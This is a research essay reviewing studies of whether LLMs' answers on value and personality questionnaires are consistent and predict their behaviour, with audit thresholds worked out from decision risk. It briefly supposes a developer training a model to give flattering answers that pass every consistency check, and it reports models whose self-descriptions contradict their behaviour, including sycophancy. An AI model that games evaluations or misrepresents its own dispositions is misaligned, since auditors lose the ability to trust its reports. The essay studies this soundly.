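*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested six models using both repeated runs and invented people. Each model answered the revised 57-item PVQ 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four told the model to answer as someone with a certain name; as someone with a certain age, gender, job and hobby; as a character it had written itself; or as a person who holds a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The paper calls this last type a value anchor.

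The researchers used the runs to check whether the values correlated with each other as they do in people. For each model and prompt, they drew a map that placed values with correlated ratings close together and measured its distance from the human map, with 0 being a perfect match. The distance ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the basic prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors. With the basic prompt, models either gave almost the same answers every time or contradicted themselves on items about the same value. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature zero, the ratings of some values did not vary, so the researchers could not calculate the correlations.

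Using different names did not always produce much variation between simulated respondents either. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4's average centred score across 300 names was 0.65 for each of six values, which suggests that it gave them all the same high rating for nearly every name. The anchored answers look much more like those of 300 different people, but only because the researchers specified in the prompts how they should differ. An alpha calculated from these answers would show that the model can reproduce how values tend to go together, but not how steady its own benevolence score is. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

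Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, calculated alpha and two related coefficients for 18 models. They created 1,250 simulated respondents by combining 50 short self-descriptions from a collection of dialogues with different instructions and answer formats. Each respondent took two personality tests, one with 300 items and one with 44. According to Jung and colleagues, eight of the 18 models showed high reliability and validity.

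In this design, alpha measures whether a model's answers to the extraversion items rise and fall together when the description changes, for example from someone who remodels homes to someone whose favourite holiday is Halloween. That would be useful to a company that gives its chatbot a character. But it is weak evidence about the model without a character, whose score could vary widely even if all 1,250 characters were coherent. Many of the simulated respondents also share a description and differ only in how the question was asked, so some of the variation that raises alpha could be an artifact of the prompt.

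The coefficient also depends on which characters the researcher invents. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports alphas for a short personality questionnaire in three populations of characters. For GPT-4, the alpha for neuroticism was 0.94 in the base population, 0.96 in a second one, and 0.71 in a third called MaxN, whose name suggests characters with as much neuroticism as possible. If all the characters in MaxN are very neurotic, they differ less on that trait, which usually lowers alpha. With a threshold of 0.80, an auditor would accept this scale in two populations and reject it in the third, although the model and the questions were the same. GPT-4's alpha for extraversion was 1.00 in all three populations, which means that its answers to the different items were almost perfectly correlated, unlike people's answers to personality tests.

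### Cut-offs from other studies

Jung and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each model's consistency with that of people. They gave 17 models three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral views, and presented each item in a separate conversation. GPT-5 reworded every item, and two researchers corrected the rewordings. The team measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed exactly the same, and calculated it for five runs of each model. They also had 150 people in the United States answer both the original and reworded versions.

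A model passed if its share was inside the range

*Q1 − 1.5 × IQR to Q3 + 1.5 × IQR*

where *Q1* and *Q3* are the limits of the middle half of the human results and *IQR* is the distance between them. Most models passed on all three questionnaires. On the racism scale, the two smallest Gemma 3 models fell below the range in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, in one.

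Comparing models with people is sensible for reworded items, since a slight change of meaning would affect both. But the accepted range is very wide because statisticians use this rule to find outliers. If the middle half of people kept between 55% and 75% of their answers, a model could change almost three-quarters of its answers and still pass. In a normal distribution, only about one person in 300 would fall below the lower limit. People answered both versions in one session and could remember their first answers, so the human results may be somewhat too high, but this would hardly make the test strict.

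The standard was much higher for reversed answer options. Earlier research had found that reversal has little effect on people, so Jung and colleagues expected the share of unchanged answers to be close to 1 and did not test it on their own participants. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 0.19 of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 0.28 on the racism scale. Random choices among six options would match about 0.17 of the time. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt had much less effect, and most models kept at least 0.75 of their answers.

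A share of identical answers equal to 1 is a reasonable ideal but a poor minimum, because random sampling changes some answers even when the prompt stays the same. An auditor could instead compare a model's consistency under reversal with its consistency when the same prompt is repeated. But the share of identical answers treats a change from 5 to 4 the same as a change from 6 to 1, so it does not show how far the benevolence score would shift. Schwager and colleagues' threshold, an artifact share below one half, is not useful in an audit without personas.

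Choi and colleagues proposed two limits for automated judges. They tested seven judges on 20 criteria for grading texts or images. Each test used the original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then used a statistical model to estimate the underlying quality of each text or image from its grades.

The researchers' first limit is a coefficient of variation below 0.1. For each of four prompts, they calculated how much the estimated quality varied among texts with the same grade. The coefficient is the standard deviation of these four figures divided by their mean. They justify the limit by noting that at least 75% of any set of values lies within two standard deviations of the mean, which here means within 20% of it. They also cite conventions from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology.

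This limit is unsuitable for questionnaire scores because a coefficient of variation requires a scale with a true zero, such as chemical concentration, and PVQ ratings have none. Suppose a model's scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. If its average benevolence score is 5.5, the coefficient is 0.09 and the score passes. Numbering the same six labels from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6 lowers the average to 4.5 and raises the coefficient to 0.11, so the score fails. An average power score of 2.0 with the same standard deviation would also fail, with a coefficient of 0.25, and centred scores near zero would have very large coefficients.

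The second limit is a marginal reliability above 0.7:

*marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (that variance + average squared uncertainty of the estimates)*

At a marginal reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation reflects real differences between texts and 30% is error. Like alpha, marginal reliability needs many different things to measure. Choi and colleagues' results show that a judge can have high marginal reliability and still be sensitive to the prompt. When judges graded images, their marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their coefficients of variation were between 0.16 and 1.32. Changing the scale sometimes made a large difference. GPT-4o's marginal reliability for judging how natural a conversation sounded was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point one. No judge met both limits on every criterion.

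Even a pass would have been only modest evidence of consistency, because the altered prompts were nearly identical to the original. Choi and colleagues treat a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test, but rewritten instructions are among the changes an auditor should worry about most when using a value questionnaire.

### Deriving the cut-off from the decision

None of these numbers depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. The auditor could instead start with the conclusion, decide how large a risk of error is acceptable, and work out the largest standard error that keeps the risk below that level.

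Take two models, A and B, whose true benevolence scores are 0.3 points apart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the measured scores put the models in the wrong order is

*chance of the wrong order = Φ(−d / √(SE²(A) + SE²(B)))*

where *d* is the true difference and *Φ* gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. In the previous section, 100 runs of a single prompt gave a standard error of 0.53. With that error for both models, the square root is 0.75, the difference is only 0.40 of it, and the order is wrong about 34% of the time. A coin would be wrong 50% of the time. Twenty prompts with five runs each gave a standard error of 0.12, which reduces the chance to about 4%.

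The auditor sees only the measured difference. If nothing else is known about the models, the same figures give the chance that a measured difference of 0.3 points is in the wrong direction. The chance is higher if the auditor has reason to think that most models are similar. For example, if true differences between models have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, it rises from 4% to about 6%.

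Rearranging the formula gives the largest acceptable standard error. The last column uses the variance components from the previous section, with two runs per prompt and separate prompts for each model.

| Accepted chance of the wrong order | Largest standard error for each model | Prompts for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 63 |

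A research group deciding which of two models to study first could accept 10%. If a hospital will buy one of the models based partly on the comparison, 1% seems more appropriate. Going from 18 prompts to 36 takes 2,880 extra calls for the full PVQ on both models, which cost little compared with most decisions that need an audit. Finding another 18 prompts that are really different may be harder.

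The number of prompts needed depends even more on the size of the difference between models than on the accepted risk. Ranking models only 0.1 points apart with a 5% risk of error would take 160 prompts per model, because halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same prompts and react to them similarly. In the earlier example with shared prompts, the standard error of the difference was 0.11, so the chance of ranking two models 0.3 points apart in the wrong order would be about 0.3%.

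When a score is compared with a fixed limit, only the score has measurement error. Suppose a contract requires a power score below 2.5 and a model scores 2.3. If the standard error is 0.12, the chance that the model's true score is over the limit is about 5%. If the standard error is 0.24, the chance rises to 20%. A model that scores 1.5 has less than a 1% chance of being over the limit, even with a standard error of 0.4. The largest acceptable standard error therefore depends on how far a model's score is from the limit, and can differ between models under the same contract. A record claim needs no minimum level of consistency. For a behaviour claim, a small standard error is necessary but not sufficient.

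If there is a population of respondents, the old reliability coefficients can be converted into standard errors by multiplying the standard deviation between respondents by √(1 − reliability). If the true benevolence scores of the models on the market had a variance of 0.12, and this were taken as the variance between respondents, a reliability of 0.70 would mean a standard error of about 0.19, and 0.90 would mean about 0.11. If the models varied more, a reliability of 0.70 would allow a larger error.

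A single fixed number is easy to check, and a developer cannot argue about it. If the threshold depends on the decision, people can choose a convenient difference and a convenient risk after seeing the scores, so the auditor should write both down before the first run. Lin calls for professional standards that specify reliability thresholds. These standards could set an accepted risk for each kind of decision instead of one coefficient for everything. They would also have to require a new test for each model version because, as Lin notes, evidence of reliability expires when the model changes.

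Choosing *d*, the minimum difference that matters, is harder. Nobody knows how a difference of 0.3 points in a power score relates to a model's behavior, so the auditor cannot yet say that 0.3 matters and 0.1 does not. Until there is evidence, the auditor has to base *d* on the wording of the claim or the contract, which makes the threshold precise but somewhat arbitrary.

### A model that always gives the same answer

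A model that answers 4 to every item would do very well by most of these standards. Its standard error is zero, and its answers don't change when someone rewords an item. If it always picks the label "somewhat like me" rather than a position in the list, reversing the options doesn't change its answers either. So a threshold on consistency alone favours models whose answers don't depend on the question, and a developer could pass it by training a model to give the same answer every time.

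Psychologists deal with people who agree with everything by including reverse-worded items. On a six-point scale, the ratings of an item and its opposite should add up to about 7. A model that always answers 6 gets 12, which is easy to spot. Lin cites research in which models agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Approving of every desirable statement can even raise Cronbach's alpha, because it may make unrelated items look as if they measure one thing.

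The PVQ has no reverse-worded items, so the auditor would have to write some and test them on people. The results would also be hard to interpret. An item and its reversal should sum to 7, but a model that always answers 4 gets 8, and an attentive model could miss by as much. Earlier studies cited by Jung and colleagues found that negating an item affects models' answers, so a bad result could come from misreading a "not". A model that says it has no goals might also reject the portraits of both a helpful man and an indifferent one.

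The auditor therefore also needs to check that the scores depend on the content of the questions. The simplest check is whether the scores for the ten values differ by more than chance would produce. The model that always answers 4 would show no such differences, though in principle a model could also show none because it cares equally about all ten values.

A stronger check is to change the content of the prompt and see whether the scores change with it. When Rozen and colleagues told models to answer as a person who holds a particular value, that value got the highest score, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle also scored high, and the values on the opposite side scored low. Of the six models, all but Gemma 2 9B followed this pattern closely. Serapio-García and colleagues used 104 adjectives to ask for personality traits at nine levels, which can show whether a score rises step by step.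 An auditor could require the power score to rise by at least a point when the prompt asks for someone who wants authority over others. If the score does not change, a low power score on the ordinary questionnaire is not informative.

The check shows that a model can express different values through the questionnaire, but its ordinary answers may still describe it incorrectly. Suppose a developer trains a model to rate every benevolence portrait 6 and every power portrait 1 unless it is prompted to play someone else. Its scores would hardly vary between prompts, it would reject the reverse-worded items, and it would change its answers when asked to play a power-hungry person. It would pass every test in this section even if it behaved no better than a model with a less flattering profile.

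## Whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour

Researchers test whether answers predict behaviour by giving models a questionnaire, observing the same models on a task, and correlating the questionnaire scores with the behaviour. A low correlation can mean that answers and behaviour are only weakly related, or that one of the measurements was noisy. Researchers can use the reliability of the measurements to estimate how far noise could have lowered the correlation.

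### How noise lowers a correlation

A score's correlation with behaviour can be no higher than the square root of the score's reliability, because the noise in the score is unrelated to what the model does. Suppose many models' power scores are compared with an error-free count of how often they take over decisions belonging to their users. If the scores have a reliability of 0.40, the models' true levels account for 40% of the variance in the scores. The standard deviation of the true levels is then √0.40, or about 0.63, times that of the scores, and the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by 0.63. Even if the true levels predicted behaviour perfectly, the observed correlation would be at most about 0.63, apart from chance variation in a small sample.

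Measurements of behaviour contain errors too, and these lower the correlation in the same way:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)*

The correction for unreliability, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.40 for the score and 0.62 for the behaviour, that square root is 0.50. An observed correlation of 0.30 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.60, a fairly strong link that noise had obscured, while an observed correlation of 0.05 corresponds to only 0.10. If the correlation is still low after the correction, researchers can no longer attribute it to measurement noise.

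A small sample could still explain the low correlation. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.09 has a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.47, and correcting for unreliability widens it. The correction removes only the noise that the reliability estimate covers. An estimate from repeated runs of one prompt leaves out the effect of new wordings, which is often larger. The correction also assumes that errors in the questionnaire score are unrelated to errors in the measured behaviour, which is doubtful when a model answers the questionnaire and does the task in one conversation.

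Averaging scores over several prompts raises the highest possible correlation between scores and behaviour. If one prompt gives a reliability of 0.40, the average over four equivalent prompts has a reliability of about 0.73, and this maximum rises from 0.63 to 0.85. But if the true correlation is zero, the observed correlation will be close to zero however many prompts are used.

An auditor judging a questionnaire score should correct its correlation with behaviour only for noise in the behaviour measure. Correcting for noise in the questionnaire as well estimates how well an error-free score would predict behaviour, and no auditor has such a score. If scores and behaviour are both roughly normally distributed, the correlation gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models also shows more of the behaviour. That chance is about 53% for a correlation of 0.09, 63% for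 0.40 and 72% for 0.63.

### Three kinds of prediction

Researchers use "predict" for at least three different things, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

| Question | Example | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Does the model with the higher power score take over more decisions? | Scores and behaviour of different models |
| Predicting one model | Does a model choose helping over control if it rates benevolence above power? | One model's answers and behaviour across statements or settings |
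| Predicting one behaviour | Does a model that says it will request few file permissions request few? | Answers about a specific behaviour and that same behaviour |

Every model might rate benevolence above power on a questionnaire and also choose helping over control in practice. The questionnaire would then describe each model correctly, but the small differences between models' scores could still be useless for choosing the most helpful one.

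### Ranking models

Jung and colleagues tested the reliability of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and also compared the scores with models' behaviour on three realistic tasks. In the first, models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted gender-stereotyped words that can affect hiring. In the second, models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The user profiles differed only in race, and the researchers checked whether models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. In the third, models gave advice on moral dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice supported care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority or purity.

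Across 16 models, lower sexism and racism scores tended to accompany more bias in the tasks, and the correlations ranged from weak to strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth and generosity in its letters for women. The morality scores were little better as predictors, since their correlations were negative or weakly positive.

Scores on the questionnaires did correlate with one another much as they do in people. The correlation between sexism and racism scores, for example, was 0.47. A researcher who checked one questionnaire only against another would have concluded that both worked.

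Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Model size may also matter, since larger models within a family tended to score lower on racism but give more biased housing advice. A larger model probably has more information about individual neighbourhoods, so its advice could vary more with users' race without a difference in anything like attitude. In both cases, an auditor who relied on the score would choose the wrong model.

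With 16 models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the weaker negative results are compatible with no relationship. This study, which used only one task for each questionnaire, is not enough evidence to treat a low sexism score as a warning sign.

The tasks may also have been too different from the questionnaires. Rejecting the claim that women seek power over men, for instance, differs from avoiding the word "warm" in a letter. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, reduced this difference by building their tasks from questionnaire items. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and turned 155 of the statements into ones about advice. For example, a statement about trying to put oneself in another's shoes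 when upset became a recommendation that upset people try to do so.

For each statement, a language model wrote 16 situational judgement tests, short scenarios in which a user described a dilemma and asked for advice. One of the two possible actions fitted the statement and the other went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements and answered each scenario 20 times in their own words. Another model matched the replies to the two actions, and the researchers agreed with all 100 matches they checked.

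Taubenfeld and colleagues mainly compared the ratings with what models recommended in scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human annotators agreed, because a model that generally recommends empathy might sensibly advise against it when the other person's wishes are plainly harmful. Even on these more open dilemmas, the ratings often failed to predict which models would recommend more of a behaviour. Including the other scenarios weakened the relationship further.

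All 25 models also placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because the share of impulsive choices depends on how attractive the scenarios make them. The scores' poor ranking of the models is stronger evidence, since every model faced the same scenarios. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot these relationships without giving coefficients, so a reader would have to reanalyse their public data to correct for noise.

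The instructions also required the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Without that rule, most models often said that both options were possible. The study therefore shows how models answer when users insist on a clear recommendation, which may differ from how they usually answer.

### An instrument built for models

Psychologists wrote all of these questionnaires for people, and their categories may not fit language models. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers or giving more background than the user asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation.

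Contreras then found five groups of items whose ratings rose and fell together across the models. The resulting scales were responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and confident opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help). The scales were very reliable by the standards of psychological tests for people. Cronbach's alpha, which has its usual meaning here because the models themselves were the respondents, was at least 0.93 on every scale. Scores from the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with scores from the last 15.

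To measure behaviour, Contreras sent the models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and these ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

| Scale | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
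| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Noise in the ratings cannot explain the gap, as the results for guardedness show most clearly. The questionnaire scores had a reliability of 0.975 across runs and the ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so the highest possible correlation was √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Raters saw fairly stable differences in how cautious the models were, but these did not match the models' descriptions of themselves. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

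Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the maximum that the reliabilities allow, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. It is also unclear what the verbosity score measures. It barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12) and correlated somewhat more with how often the model offered further help (0.35).

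The choice of raters affected the result for responsiveness. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing several scales. Someone who validated the questionnaire only against a language model's ratings could have reported a respectable result. Taubenfeld and colleagues also used a model as judge, but their study is less open to this problem because the model only had to recognise which of two actions a reply recommended.

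Noise could still matter because Contreras's correction uses stability across runs of a fixed prompt, and the study did not test paraphrases. It did include 60 items in which models chose how they would respond to a described situation. These ranked the models quite differently from the rating items on the same topics, with an average correlation of −0.07. The two formats may measure different things. If they are supposed to measure the same thing, the reliability across formats is close to zero, and the corrected correlations in the table could be far too low. An auditor would then still have to reject the score, but for poor reliability instead of poor validity.

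### Predicting one model

An auditor often needs to assess a single model rather than rank several. Taubenfeld and colleagues also analysed each of their 25 models separately, checking whether a model that agreed more with one statement than another also recommended that behaviour more often in the matching scenarios. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits, models recommended the behaviour less often when their agreement was higher. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the ratings have little predictive value, not as a stable inverse relationship that someone could exploit.

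One can also change a model's settings and see whether its answers and behaviour change together. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, did this with 12 instruction-tuned models, using three system prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. The models completed the Big Five Inventory, which measures five broad personality traits, and a questionnaire on self-regulation. In separate conversations, they did tasks on four subjects:

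- Risk-taking: the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones.
- Stereotyping: the model matched names associated with different social groups to positive and negative words.
- Honesty: the model answered factual questions and stated its confidence twice, so that the researchers could compare its confidence with its accuracy and with its second estimate.
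- Sycophancy: the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all links, 68% went in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen-235B, but only Qwen-235B's result was clearly above chance.

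An auditor does not need scores to predict behaviour in the same direction as they do in people. If agreeable answers reliably went with less sycophancy in some model, they would still predict its behaviour, even though the opposite holds in people. And 24% is well above the 5% of significant results expected by chance. But the direction varies between models and tasks, so the auditor would have to measure the behaviour first to find out what the score means.

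Han and colleagues also tried to change the scores by giving models an agreeable persona, using three styles of prompt. They then tested how well a statistical model could detect the persona from the models' answers or behaviour. Self-reported agreeableness predicted the persona every time, with coefficients from about 3.6 to 4.4, while sycophancy predicted it weakly and inconsistently, with coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. A persona with strong self-regulation also raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

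This experiment suggests that when a company changes a system prompt and presents a better questionnaire profile as proof of improvement, the new prompt may have changed only the profile. However, Han and colleagues used only two personas and two tasks, and they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Predicting one behaviour

Several of the same researchers later questioned what this result showed. In people, correlations between broad personality traits and a specific behaviour rarely exceed about 0.20, so a personality test might fail to predict what models do simply because it is a weak predictor for anyone. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. The theory holds that people's intentions predict what they do,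 and that these intentions depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. The questions therefore name the behaviour and the situation. For example, a model rates its intention to turn over cards carefully in a specific card game instead of its general cautiousness. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The experiment covered 11 models and the same four subjects: risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. In one version, each model answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with the same temperature, seed and system prompt but no record of its answers. Neither version included an instruction to act consistently. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour over about 54 conditions.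 The correlations therefore show whether one model's answers and behaviour change together, but not whether the scores rank the 11 models correctly.

When the model could still see its questionnaire answers, the specific questions predicted its behaviour fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.40 across honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking. The best Big Five trait for each task had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Everything else was the same, so this is good evidence that the type of question affects how well scores predict behaviour.

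Separating the conversations affected the four tasks very differently. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one version matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

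When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were run in separate conversations, honesty scores kept most of their correlation with behaviour, but sycophancy scores lost all of it. The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the conversations were separate, with a correlation of 0.59, so the loss came from a change in behaviour rather than from unstable answers. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been acting as a weak instruction. A model that has just answered questions about resisting pressure may resist it a few lines later, then go back to agreeing with users when the questions are gone. Conversations in a real product don't include the questionnaire, so only the correlation from separate conversations is relevant to an audit.

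The correlation was negative on the stereotyping task. Under settings where a model's answers expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias, the model made more stereotyped choices, whether or not the conversation was shared. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They therefore count the result as support for their theory, but leave the task out of the average of 0.40. A sceptic could reply that a theory is rather easy to confirm if positive correlations support it on some tasks and negative ones support it on another. An auditor who took the stated intention at face value would expect less stereotyping under the settings that produced more.

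With the four tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models had a clearly positive correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour across separate conversations. Moving from the same conversation to separate ones lowered Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation from 0.75 to 0.65, raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.38 to 0.66, and lowered Qwen 235B's from 0.72 to −0.14. An auditor also can't infer one model's coherence from the developer's other models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even with its questionnaire answers in the same conversation. The auditor would have to run the behavioural tests to find out whether a model's answers match its behaviour. If they do, the questionnaire might serve as a quick check between full tests until the developer changes the model.

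Giving the models 30 different personas made their answers more stable between conversations in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task. But the honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38, the sycophancy correlation rose only to 0.09, and none of the nine incoherent models became coherent.

The claim that models reach human levels of coherence also needs some care. The human figure compares different people, who usually state their intentions some time before they act, while the 0.40 figure compares different settings of one model that can still see its answers. The human situation is closer to the tests in separate conversations, where only honesty reached a similar level.

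Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that even the honesty result is provisional. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which usually described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The honesty versions were not opposites, so the researchers could not cleanly apply one of their checks for a general habit of agreeing. "Honesty" in this task also means only that a model's stated confidence is accurate and steady, so the correlation of 0.53 gives no information about whether the model would deceive a user.

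### From personality and prejudice to values

None of these five studies used the PVQ. Han and colleagues studied personality and self-regulation, and suggest Schwartz's questionnaire for future work. Taubenfeld and colleagues studied traits related to emotional intelligence, Contreras studied the habits of AI assistants, and Kocielnik and colleagues studied personality and specific intentions. Jung and colleagues came closest to studying values, with a questionnaire on moral foundations such as care and authority, but most of their evidence concerns prejudice.

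*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), cited by Taubenfeld and colleagues, compared models' stated values with their choices of action and found discrepancies across cultural settings. According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, the study did not use items from psychological questionnaires and relied on fixed mappings between statements and actions instead of open-ended replies. It therefore suggests that models can state one value and choose actions that reflect another, but it doesn't show how well a PVQ score predicts behaviour.

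Value scores might predict behaviour better than personality scores, because the PVQ ranks priorities, and predicting a choice between obeying a rule and helping a user requires a ranking. Few of the tasks in these studies tested this by making two values compete directly. But the PVQ's portrait of someone who wants to be in charge is as general as a personality item about being cautious, and mentions no task, tool or user. If Kocielnik and colleagues are right that general questions are the problem, the PVQ has the same problem. The poor results for the moral foundations questionnaire also suggest that asking about values instead of traits does not solve it.

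The second argument seems stronger to me than the first, but neither replaces a direct test.

A direct test would give the PVQ to a range of models under many prompts, put each model in tasks where two of the ten values conflict, and compare its choices with its centred scores. Testing whether the scores rank models correctly would take roughly 190 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20, which is about the highest found between broad personality traits and behaviour in people. There are probably not that many sufficiently different models. Testing whether the scores predict one model's choices is more practical, because researchers can write as many tasks as they need. They would have to give the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations, and repeat the test for each model whose score an auditor wants to use.

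## Why consistent answers can still mislead

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. Its conscientiousness score averaged 4.69 out of 5, compared with a human average of 3.55, and had a standard deviation of only 0.16. Its scores on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were also more flattering than people's and varied similarly little.

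GPT-5 might answer conscientiousness items consistently because it has a stable tendency to work carefully, or because it can detect what the items measure and gives the answer people approve of every time. A reliability test would not show which explanation is correct.

### Comparing answers with replies to real queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to questions about their values with the replies the models are likely to give users. The study tested eight open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model took the 40-item and 21-item PVQ and two versions of the Big Five Inventory, with the answer options in both natural orders.

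The replies came from the *Value Portrait* dataset (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which contains 104 real queries, some sent to chatbots and others posted on Reddit or sent to an advice column. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query. About 46 people rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, and the same people took the 21-item PVQ. A reply received a benevolence tag if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' benevolence scores.

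This labelling method is indirect, but simpler methods did badly. When Han, Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies expressing particular values, only 11% passed the correlation test for the intended value. The tags still contain a lot of noise. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more arises by chance about 2% of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, chance would produce roughly 110 tags even if no reply were related to any value. The dataset has 286 tags in total.

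For each value, Song and colleagues calculated

*score = mean over queries of the mean log-probability of the replies tagged with that value*

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a number closer to zero means a more likely reply. In Qwen2.5-72B, benevolence replies averaged −161.8 and power replies −198.2, so benevolence ranks above power. The researchers then compared the order of the values or traits in each pair of profiles.

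| Profiles compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 40-item PVQ and 21-item PVQ | 0.74 |
| 40-item PVQ and replies | 0.31 |
| 21-item PVQ and replies | 0.28 |
| Long and short Big Five Inventory | 0.77 |
| Long Big Five Inventory and replies | 0.26 |
| Short Big Five Inventory and replies | 0.11 |

The correlation between the 40-item PVQ and the replies ranged from −0.08 in Qwen3-30B to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-72B. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. Most other differences varied from model to model, so an auditor could not correct the questionnaire scores by applying the same adjustment to every model.

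### How much the comparison proves

The value tags explained 53% of the variation in ratings on the 40-item PVQ, compared with about 23% for random labels. In the replies, they explained 2% to 7%, compared with about 4% expected for random labels. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency of the questionnaire answers does not come from a stable disposition.

Alternatively, if the tags explain nothing, the ten reply scores may be mostly noise, which would keep their correlation with any questionnaire low. Length is one likely source of noise, because a long reply has a lower log-probability than a short one whatever values it expresses. The formula also doesn't compare the five replies to the same query with one another. When the researchers used the average log-probability per token instead, agreement with the two PVQ versions fell to −0.04 and −0.16. Agreement is therefore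 low under both scoring rules, but how low depends heavily on the rule.

Human ratings of the same replies did show some grouping by value. The value tags explained 8.4% of the variation, compared with 2.3% for random labels, so they carry some information. People's PVQ profiles also predicted which replies they would identify with, but only weakly (the partial correlation for individual ratings was 0.06). It would be unreasonable to expect a model's PVQ profile to predict single replies much better.

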